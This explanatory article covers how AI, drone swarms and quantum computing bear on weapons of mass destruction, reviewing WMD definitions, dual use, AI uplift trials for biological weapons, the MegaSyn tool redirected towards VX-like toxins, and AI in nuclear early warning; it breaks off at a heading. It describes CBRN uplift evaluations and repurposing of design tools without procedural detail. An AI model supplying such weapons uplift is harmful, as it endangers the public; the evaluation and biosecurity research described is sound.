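# AI, drone swarms and quantum computing in weapons of mass destruction, and scientists' calls for restraint

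## Weapons of mass destruction, dual use and the three technologies

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons and, under some definitions, any other weapon that can do comparable damage. Most states and nearly all armed groups have never built one, because the work takes scarce materials, skilled people and, for nuclear weapons, industrial facilities. Artificial intelligence (AI), swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves, and quantum computing have raised the question of how long that will remain true, although people develop all three largely for civilian purposes. Some of the scientists closest to these technologies have called for restraint, meaning a decision not to pursue, publish, fund or deploy something that they or others could.

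The three technologies pose different threats. An AI system might explain how a weapon works, a drone swarm might carry a weapon or be one, and a quantum computer might break the codes that protect a government's communications. Public debate often lumps these threats together as "weapons of mass destruction", a term that is itself less precise than it sounds.

### What the term covers

Officials and scholars define WMD either by type, with a list of weapons, or by effect, with a threshold of death or destruction. The US government has repeatedly done both. Seth Carus, a researcher at the US National Defense University, found 20 different official American definitions, which the weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn presents in six families in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020). Whether an event counts as a WMD attack depends on the definition used, as three test cases show: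 the murder of the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov in London in 1978 with a pellet of ricin, a truck bomb that kills hundreds, and a cyberattack that causes massive disruption but kills nobody.

| What the definition covers | Ricin murder | Truck bomb | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Yes | No | No |
| The same, plus radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion (together "CBRN") | Yes | No | No |
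| CBRN weapons plus high explosives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only those CBRN weapons that cause massive destruction or kill large numbers | No | No | No |
| Any weapon that causes massive destruction or kills large numbers | No | Yes | No |
| Any means of mass destruction or mass effect, disruption included | No | Yes | Yes |

A definition that lists weapons is quick to apply, but it doesn't explain why they are included, so it doesn't help a lawyer decide whether a new weapon belongs on the list. A definition based on a threshold provides that reason but is too broad. Kallenborn points out that it would cover large conventional bombs and the airliners used in the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were not built as weapons.

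Carus favours a United Nations definition that combines the two approaches. It lists atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, then adds any future weapon with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other listed weapons. Kallenborn mistakenly dates this wording to the General Assembly in 1946. In its resolution of 24 January 1946, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, the Assembly asked a new atomic energy commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", but it did not define the phrase. The definition came in August 1948 from the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments, which needed to settle which weapons lay outside its remit.

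Kallenborn thinks the UN's 1948 wording fails. Ricin has mostly killed one person at a time, so he argues that even a handgun could count as "comparable" to the biological weapons on the list. This is a little unfair, since the diplomats presumably had whole arsenals of chemical and biological weapons in mind. But he is right that they set no numerical threshold, for deaths or anything else.

States have still kept the definition of WMD open-ended. In November 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, again adopted a Belarusian resolution against developing new types of WMD. SB News' *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*, which relays the Belarusian foreign ministry's account, reports that 177 countries supported it. Such resolutions are not binding. Other writers would rather change the term, and War on the Rocks' *When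 the world's at stake* suggests "weapons of mass effect" and "weapons of mass disruption" as possible replacements. Kallenborn responds to those who prefer "CBRN" that any umbrella term groups unlike weapons together.

Classifying a weapon as a WMD has some legal effect. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty forbid states from stationing WMD on the ocean floor or in orbit, but neither defines the term. If Kallenborn is right that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are WMD, both treaties apply to them. The four CBRN types are generally accepted as WMD, but the case for any other weapon has to be argued separately.

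### Dual use

Dual use describes knowledge or technology that serves peaceful purposes but can also be used for weapons. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, for example, and the German army released it as a poison gas near Ypres in April 1915. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A town of ten thousand people that stored enough chlorine to treat water for ten million would have to explain why. But danger alone does not make a stockpile a weapon. Kallenborn notes that terrorists might cause mass casualties by attacking a chemical plant, but that this does not make the plant a WMD.

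The quantity test works much less well for software. An inspector can weigh chlorine but not, in any useful sense, a trained AI model. The same copy can serve a hospital and a weapons programme equally well, so telling peaceful use from weapons use depends almost entirely on intent, which is what outsiders see least. Drones fall somewhere in between, because inspectors can count them but the civilian and military versions may be the same product. Schoernig and Sauer, in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, describe how many of the cheap one-way drones in Russia's war against Ukraine are commercial quadcopters that fighters have converted.

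Controls strict enough to stop every misuse of dual-use technology would therefore also stop some of its civilian uses. *A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard, 2025), a memo written for a G7-led partnership against WMD, describes these uses alongside the risks. Public-health analysts use AI to track outbreaks, and engineers use it to monitor gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for power stations and can enrich it further for bombs. Synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, was critical to developing COVID-19 vaccines quickly, and researchers had a candidate in human trials 66 days after the virus's genome became public.

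### The three technologies

Two kinds of AI system matter most here. A language model learns to predict what comes next in text by training on vast amounts of it, and its developers then train it further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. ChatGPT is the best-known example. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as the sequences and structures of proteins, and predicts how a molecule will behave or proposes new ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks.

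Bajema and Zarka (2025) explain in *Revolution or Evolution?* that general and specialised AI systems help different people. Anyone can use a public language model, so small groups and poorer states will probably rely on one. Custom systems need curated data, computing power and experts, which favours rich states. Bajema and Zarka also warned in September 2025 that a novice may be unable to tell a model's sound answers from its plausible errors. Models have improved a great deal since. The two kinds of system were already becoming harder to distinguish then, and language models that work as agents, operating other software for a user, are now common.

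A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust their behaviour in response to one another to pursue a single objective. If the swarm loses a few drones, the rest can rearrange themselves. Kallenborn distinguishes swarms from drones en masse, which are many drones that do not communicate with one another and that people control live or through preset instructions. The two can look alike from the ground. The thousand or so drones that drew the Olympic rings in the sky in 2018, which Kallenborn uses as an example of swarming, were probably drones en masse, because drones in a light show normally fly paths that a programmer set beforehand.

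The difference between a swarm and a large number of uncoordinated drones matters in practice. A defender can break up a swarm by jamming the links between its drones, but jamming those links does not work against drones that exchange no data. A few people can direct more drones in a swarm, because the swarm does part of the work that would otherwise need human attention. Anyone can buy drones to use in large numbers, but making them coordinate is a serious engineering problem, and probably hardest for groups outside government. The term "autonomous weapon" usually means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Not every armed swarm fits this definition, because a person may still choose the targets.

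A quantum computer works with qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of the two. Fully describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, or about a thousand trillion for fifty qubits. But reading out the qubits yields only one result, so the machine can't simply try that many answers at once. Quantum computers have an advantage only on problems whose mathematics lets programmers make wrong answers cancel out. Factoring large numbers is one such problem, and much of the encryption on the internet relies on factoring being hard. For this reason, Schoernig and Sauer single out encryption as the area where quantum computing could upset security, though they consider the technology very early in its development. Chemists also hope to use quantum computers to simulate molecules. Quantum sensors are a separate and more mature technology, and Vestergaard describes uses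 ranging from the atomic clocks in satellite navigation to oil exploration.

### The treaties

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all members but five promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and has an inspectorate to check compliance. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 restricts weapons such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus and also use it to discuss autonomous weapons. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees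 text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). None of the four treaties mentions AI models or quantum computers.

### Five links from knowledge to use

Saying that a technology brings mass-casualty weapons closer means little without saying which step it makes easier. Bajema and Zarka divide weapons development into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation (turning the material into a usable weapon) and delivery, and treat intent separately. Combining production with weaponisation and adding the decision at the end gives a chain of five steps.

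| Link | What it takes | Technologies that might affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding how a weapon works and how to make it | AI above all; quantum computing perhaps, through simulation |
| Materials | Obtaining ingredients and equipment | AI to a small degree, as a source of information |
| Production | Making enough, and making it into a weapon | AI, mainly in combination with automated laboratories |
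| Delivery | Getting the weapon to its target | Drone swarms; AI in planning and guidance |
| Decision to use | A choice by a government or group to attack | AI in warning and targeting systems; quantum computing, if it exposed secret communications |

Drones have long been part of the delivery link. Schoernig and Sauer recall that when governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles, they included unmanned aircraft because they expected drones to carry WMD, not because they foresaw cheap platforms for ordinary explosives. A swarm armed with ordinary explosives needs no exotic material, so its chain is much shorter than that of a nuclear or biological weapon.

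Anyone starting from nothing has to get through every link. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has an even chance at each of the first four links, and so a one in sixteen chance (about 6 per cent) of passing them all. An AI system that made the knowledge certain would double that to one in eight, the most that better knowledge alone could achieve. The doubling hardly matters if one of the remaining links is close to hopeless. Obtaining fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion, is close to hopeless for nearly everyone except states, and Bajema and Zarka stress that AI cannot produce it. A technology that eases several links at once is more worrying, because the gains multiply.

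States that already have nuclear arsenals have been through the first four links, and only the decision remains. They make it through nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Bajema and Zarka report that several nuclear-armed states are already testing or fielding AI for early warning and targeting, and they think the focus on AI and biology has drawn attention away from this.

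Overall, Bajema and Zarka judge that AI is changing WMD development gradually and has not yet revolutionised it. They see the largest effect in research and the smallest where the outcome depends on scarce materials and hands-on skill. Their judgement is expert opinion rather than measurement, based on a literature review, interviews, a survey of specialists and a workshop, and it predates the models of 2026. The conclusion about materials will probably remain valid, but the one about skill is less certain, and they themselves expect that robotics could weaken that barrier.

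Intent is even harder to estimate. Information about biological weapons became easier to find over three decades, yet few non-state groups went from interest to action, and guns and bombs remain easier to get and control. This record is evidence against the more alarming forecasts. But it comes from a period when all the old obstacles were still in place, and it cannot show how many people wanted such a weapon but gave up because the work looked too hard.

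## How AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons

No ingredient of chemical or biological weapons is as hard to get as the fissile material in a nuclear weapon, and many of the chemicals, microbes and machines used to make them also have civilian uses. Lack of knowledge and skill is therefore a larger part of the barrier than it is for nuclear weapons, and AI might supply some of both.

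Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. A chatbot that explains a textbook chapter gives no uplift to someone who could have read and understood the chapter anyway, even if the conversation looks alarming.

Chatbots and agents could bring people with little training closer to competence, while specialised design tools could let trained scientists attempt something new. Evidence about novices is of little use for judging the effect on experts, or vice versa, because a novice who cannot make a known poison has no use for a new one, and an experienced biologist does not need a chatbot to explain how to keep cells alive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a continuing debate about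 which group gains more. Developers are also adding chat interfaces to design software, but Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier this makes the tools for a beginner.

### What AI can do at each link

A language model can help someone learn faster than they could by searching, because it gathers scattered public information, explains it at the reader's level and answers follow-up questions. Bengio and colleagues add that models can now provide some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally learn in the laboratory and seldom write down. But much of the written information was already public, so the gain may be smaller than the quality of the answers suggests.

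AI can help much less with obtaining materials, although Bengio and colleagues list help with regulatory obstacles among the risks. Someone seeking materials still has to deal with suppliers and licences, and companies that make DNA to order may screen the request.

Production happens in a laboratory, where cultures die, reactions fail and instruments give odd readings. A model can suggest what went wrong, and newer ones can do so from photographs or live video, but the person still has to do the work by hand. People mostly disagree about whether such advice is enough for someone to produce these weapons.

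There is very little public evidence about delivery. Researchers who studied it closely could break national security laws or the weapons treaties, or publish something dangerous, and governments classify much of what they know. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often rely on harmless substitute tasks, such as making medicines or growing low-risk bacteria. Those tasks can show whether people learn laboratory work, but not whether anyone could turn the product into a weapon that kills many people.

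The choice of link matters even more when the chances are unequal. Suppose, in a second example with invented numbers, that a group has a 0.5 chance of learning what it needs to know, 0.2 of getting the materials, 0.05 of managing production and 0.1 of delivering the weapon. Its chance of doing all four is the product, 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

| Case | Knowledge | Materials | Production | Delivery | All four |
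|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| AI that explains the subject well | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| AI that gets people through the laboratory work | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Raising the chance of success with knowledge from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the total by 1.8, while raising the chance in production from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies it by ten. Perfect help at one step can multiply the total by at most one divided by the present chance of success at that step, which is 2 for knowledge and 20 for production. A very knowledgeable AI system might therefore add little danger if it helps only with a step where people already often succeed.

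Multiplying the chances is a simplification because the steps are not independent. A group that includes a good biologist will do better at several of them. People can also try again. If each attempt at production had a 0.05 chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be about 0.64 (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because someone who doesn't understand a mistake will probably repeat it. An adviser who could diagnose the mistake would make later attempts more likely to succeed, and that may be the most useful thing a language model could do for a novice.

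### Design tools and the 2022 experiment

The best-known demonstration used drug-discovery software from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company. While preparing for a security conference in Switzerland, its researchers asked how the software, MegaSyn, could be misused. MegaSyn proposes new molecules and normally uses toxicity data to avoid harmful side effects. The researchers had it look instead for toxic molecules similar to the nerve agent VX. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported in 2022 that it produced 40,000 substances in under six hours, running on a 2015 Mac with open-source data. The list included VX itself, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules. Fabio Urbina, one of the researchers, found it "a little surreal" how closely the process resembled their ordinary work.

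The software produced a list of 40,000 candidates, but journalists and officials have since repeated the figure, often implying that it had invented 40,000 weapons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, notes that the researchers showed how easily someone could redirect such a tool and how many structures it would then propose, but that nobody synthesised or tested any of the new ones. Their toxicity was only predicted, and the experiment did not establish whether a chemist could make them, whether they would be stable enough to store, or whether anyone could spread them effectively.

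The researchers had advanced only the knowledge step of the chain, and only a part of it that hardly held attackers back. Known nerve agents are lethal enough for any attacker, and a group that cannot make them gains nothing from a list of alternatives. New molecules would probably interest a state weapons programme more, since a state has chemists to sort through the candidates and laboratories to test them. The experiment did show that the safety of such software depended on its users' intentions, because a small company needed only one night to reverse its purpose.

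Since then, researchers have connected AI to the laboratory. In 2023, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* presented Coscientist, a language-model agent that could search documentation, write code and run multi-step chemistry experiments on robotic equipment, with some human involvement. Its developers called it a proof of concept and pointed out the risk of misuse. Even so, chemistry has received less scrutiny than biology. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* criticizes this imbalance in the past two decades of work on dual use, and Bengio and colleagues observe it in the testing of AI models.

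Biological design tools have moved from single molecules to whole genomes. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a biological model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first genome-scale design by generative AI. The virus infects bacteria, not people. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues that AI-designed viruses are a reason to build several layers of defence now, before anyone shows that an AI-enabled weapon works. This is a reasonable argument for preparing early, but it doesn't establish that a tool that can design a bacterial virus can also design a human pathogen. Designs of all kinds often fail when researchers test them. Bengio and colleagues point out that such tools can still speed up research, because testing a batch of machine-made designs takes less time than producing designs by hand.

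Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards against misuse. In a separate study, researchers judged that 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both. These ratings are judgements about what a tool can do and who can get it, not counts of actual misuse.

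There is a little evidence that trained scientists, not only novices, use AI in worrying ways. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which the AI company Anthropic found scientists using its Claude chatbot for biological research that it considered risky. Anthropic blocked the conversations, though no law required it to. Such research can be legitimate, so the cases are better evidence of a dual-use problem than of weapons programmes. They also show a weakness in the public research on uplift, nearly all of which is about people with little or no training.

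### Expert scores and novices at a keyboard

Much of the alarm about novices began with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. The most cited is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on it, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the questions were in the experts' own specialties. Also in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with additional safeguards because, according to Bengio and colleagues, their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice towards a biological weapon.

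Uplift depends on what a person can do with a model, which the model's own score doesn't measure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested uplift in 57 novices, using tasks that people can complete at a computer. Ten of the novices had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had technical training and could program, and most of them did one long task either with or without the models. The participants worked on eight sets of problems and had up to 13 hours for the most demanding. Those without AI could still search the internet.

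Access to the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16 × more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets of problems for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the fourth, about molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5 per cent and the novices with AI 25.3 per cent. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

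However, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49.2 per cent, about twice the assisted novices' score. On a long virology task where Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, AI made no significant difference (58.2 per cent without it and 53.4 per cent with it). They suspect that much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right source, although they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

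Other researchers have asked people to plan imaginary attacks and had specialists grade the plans. In an early RAND Corporation study, 15 teams planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or language models from the summer of 2023, and RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group of non-experts planned without a model and then revised the plan with one, a second group never had a model, and a third had one from the start. The graders did not know which group had written each plan. Gupta and colleagues set the threshold for material uplift in advance, and only the radiological plans passed it. Some assisted plans for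 other weapon types received expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the chemical and biological plans did not show a confirmed gain overall. The result applies to one company's unreleased model, and the graders estimated whether the plans would work without seeing anyone try them.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on production comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, or 39 four-hour sessions, in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Both groups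 had the same five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

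This null result is weak because almost everyone in both groups failed, so the trial provided little information about the difference between them. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey expected 12 and 27 per cent. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and its margin of error ranged from a large reduction to a gain of about 2.6 times.

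The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. This difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

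The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real group would have to obtain, and they never had to join the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study at home, ask a knowledgeable friend or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined group could do. Bengio and colleagues, writing before these results came out, described the earlier evidence as mixed. Older trials had found little or no effect, while a recent one found that AI helped substantially with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. The earlier laboratory studies that Hong and colleagues reviewed were pilots with ten people or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

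### Why benchmark scores and laboratory results diverge

A model can beat 94 per cent of virologists on a test yet make no clear difference to people in a laboratory, partly because specialists write the test questions and include the relevant facts and the right technical terms. A novice may not know which facts matter or recognise a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, participants who used the models more did no better at the cell task than those who used them less, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong.

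Laboratory evidence is also messier than test material. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The company explained that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the failed experiments, unclear pictures and conflicting observations of ordinary work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on the new tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

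A high benchmark score can overstate how much a model would help a novice in the laboratory. The score is an average over separate questions, but in a laboratory procedure one uncorrected error can spoil every later step. If a procedure involved twenty decisions and a novice followed advice that was right 90 per cent of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake would be about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). An expert would notice and correct many of the errors, while a novice would miss most of them.

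Some skills are also hard to put into words. Judging by eye whether cells are healthy, or keeping a sample free of contamination, is probably easier to learn by watching someone do it than from a description. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think that it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

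Hong and colleagues saw the gap between scores and laboratory results as a reason to test AI in physical laboratories as well as on computers. Measuring that gap properly will take more than one trial. The Hewlett Foundation has given $3.4 million for research on the gap, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

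Many people took the trial as confirmation that hands-on skill is the real barrier. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which is computer work that should have suited a language model.

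In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces but only 12 succeeded, so most of the failures seemed to have happened while carrying out the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but had then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is a success rate of 41 per cent, about double the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

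The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The researchers expect a new trial to find more uplift.

This makes the trial a poor guide to what current models can do, but it doesn't remove the skill barrier. Of the 29 people with a workable design, 17 still failed, even though the 29 were probably among the more able participants, since they had chosen correctly where others had not. With better advice, more people would have reached the manual work, but some of them would have failed there. Rodriguez and colleagues also studied only one task, and they compared the answers of old and new models without putting new novices in a laboratory.

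### Whether skill and materials will remain the barrier

Historical evidence supports the view that the danger is overstated. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks failed before it turned to the nerve agent sarin. Scholars of weapons programmes have long argued that written instructions leave out much of the knowledge needed, which stays with experienced people and teams. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts today similarly think the difficulty of getting equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures would still stop most novices. In the trial, more than nine in ten people failed to finish the three central tasks, even though they were given a laboratory and materials and nobody tried to stop them.

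In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an October 2026 article for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers too many things. They arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without, following a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a serious barrier but argue that the simplest forms of misuse would not need it. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that some 7,500 students, many still at school, compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering living organisms.

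The distinction is useful, though the numbers are weaker evidence than Jia and colleagues want them to be. Students learn over months or years, with teachers and in working laboratories, so their success shows that ordinary people can acquire these skills, but not that they can do so alone and in secret. The trial gives better evidence, which partly supports each side. Over half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Assembling DNA and producing the virus turned out to be harder than the researchers had thought. The difficulty of making a particular weapon therefore depends on which skills it requires. Public researchers cannot discuss that in detail, which is one reason the argument is hard to settle.

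Automation could also reduce the need for laboratory skill. Coscientist was an early example, and Bengio and colleagues describe newer agents that combine a chat interface, biological design tools and control of laboratory equipment. An agent can also design a protein, test it and try again. For now, automated laboratories probably help companies, universities and states much more than a lone novice, who would have to buy the machines or use somebody else's, and the owner might notice. If automated laboratory services become cheap and common, preventing misuse will depend on how carefully their owners check what customers ask them to make.

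Forecasters expect that if AI greatly improves novices' success in the laboratory, the overall danger will rise by a smaller amount. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. If such outbreaks depended only on a simple chain of steps, making one step five times as likely to succeed would make an outbreak five times as likely. The forecasters presumably expected a smaller increase because outbreaks can also start with a laboratory accident or with people who already have the skills, and because novices would still face the other steps. These are informed guesses, and the same groups had greatly overestimated success in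 the original trial.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because a barrier can be real and still be getting lower. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that language models have made expert knowledge much easier to reach, but that the models of mid-2025 gave novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory. Current models probably give more. If AI raised the invented chance of success in production from 0.05 to 0.5, delivery (0.1) and materials (0.2) would replace production as the hardest steps, and an attacker's access to materials would matter more than it does now.

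## How AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

AI would do little to help a new state build a bomb, because the main barrier is still getting fissile material. Machine learning also needs a lot of relevant data, and the nuclear-armed states keep most data on weapon design secret. Bajema and Zarka, who sum up AI's effect as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", give the example of using it to improve the 3D printing of specialised components. A new state might also use AI to run simulations, and could save some time if it already had enriched uranium or plutonium.

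AI matters more for existing arsenals. The nine nuclear-armed states had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures reported in Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all Russian or American. AI could make nuclear war more likely in four ways: by misleading the people who watch for an attack, by taking over the launch, by putting false information in front of leaders, and by finding the missiles and submarines that a state relies on to retaliate.

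### Early warning and decision support

In a typical early-warning system, satellites look for the heat of rocket engines and radars pick up the missiles later in flight. Software sorts the signals, officers check anything suspicious, and warnings that pass these checks go to the leadership. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that American systems already automate part of this work and that AI could change how they process, verify and present information. For example, an AI system might pick out a launch among thousands of harmless signals, or summarise the situation for a president and list the options.

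Much of the AI that shapes a nuclear decision will be outside the nuclear system. Sethi (2026) points to intelligence gathering, data processing and target identification, all of which feed into nuclear command. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but such a promise doesn't cover AI's influence on the information those humans use to decide.

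These systems are also hard to build well. Machine learning works best with many past examples, but there have been only a few nuclear crises. In a SIPRI study, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) add that officers may be unable to tell how a model reached its conclusion. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was being integrated into these systems without the safeguards to manage it.

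### How often an alarm is real

Even a very accurate warning system gives mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that the chance of an attack at any given reading is one in a million, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 readings without an attack. Out of 100 million readings, 100 would coincide with an attack, and the system would catch 99 of them. The other 99,999,900 readings would produce about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real in 99 cases out of roughly 10,100, or about 1 per cent of the time:

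P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats American warning signals in the same way, with missed signals and false alerts as the two kinds of error. The numbers here are invented, and the first, a one-in-a-million chance of attack, is set high. If the system took a reading every minute, that chance would mean an attack about every two years. The system would also give about 53 false alarms a year. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones most affect the result.

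| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Detection improves from 99% to 99.99% | 1% |
| False alarms fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| A second, independent sensor with the same error rates also gives an alarm | 99% |
| The second sensor also gives an alarm, but it shares 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms | 50% |
| One sensor gives an alarm during a crisis in which the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

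A second sensor helps a lot in checking a warning if it fails for different reasons than the first, while better detection adds almost nothing. This is the idea behind "dual phenomenology", described in War on the Rocks, in which the United States checks a warning with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. China probably lacks this safeguard, according to Richter and Tom in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. They find that Chinese experts are interested in combining data from different sensors and optimistic that AI can tell real attacks from false ones. It might, but if a single model interprets the data from both sensors, one mistake can affect both readings and remove much of the benefit of having two.

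People are right to take an alarm more seriously when an attack is more likely, but in a crisis they may misjudge how likely one is.

### Deference, time and the alarm of 1983

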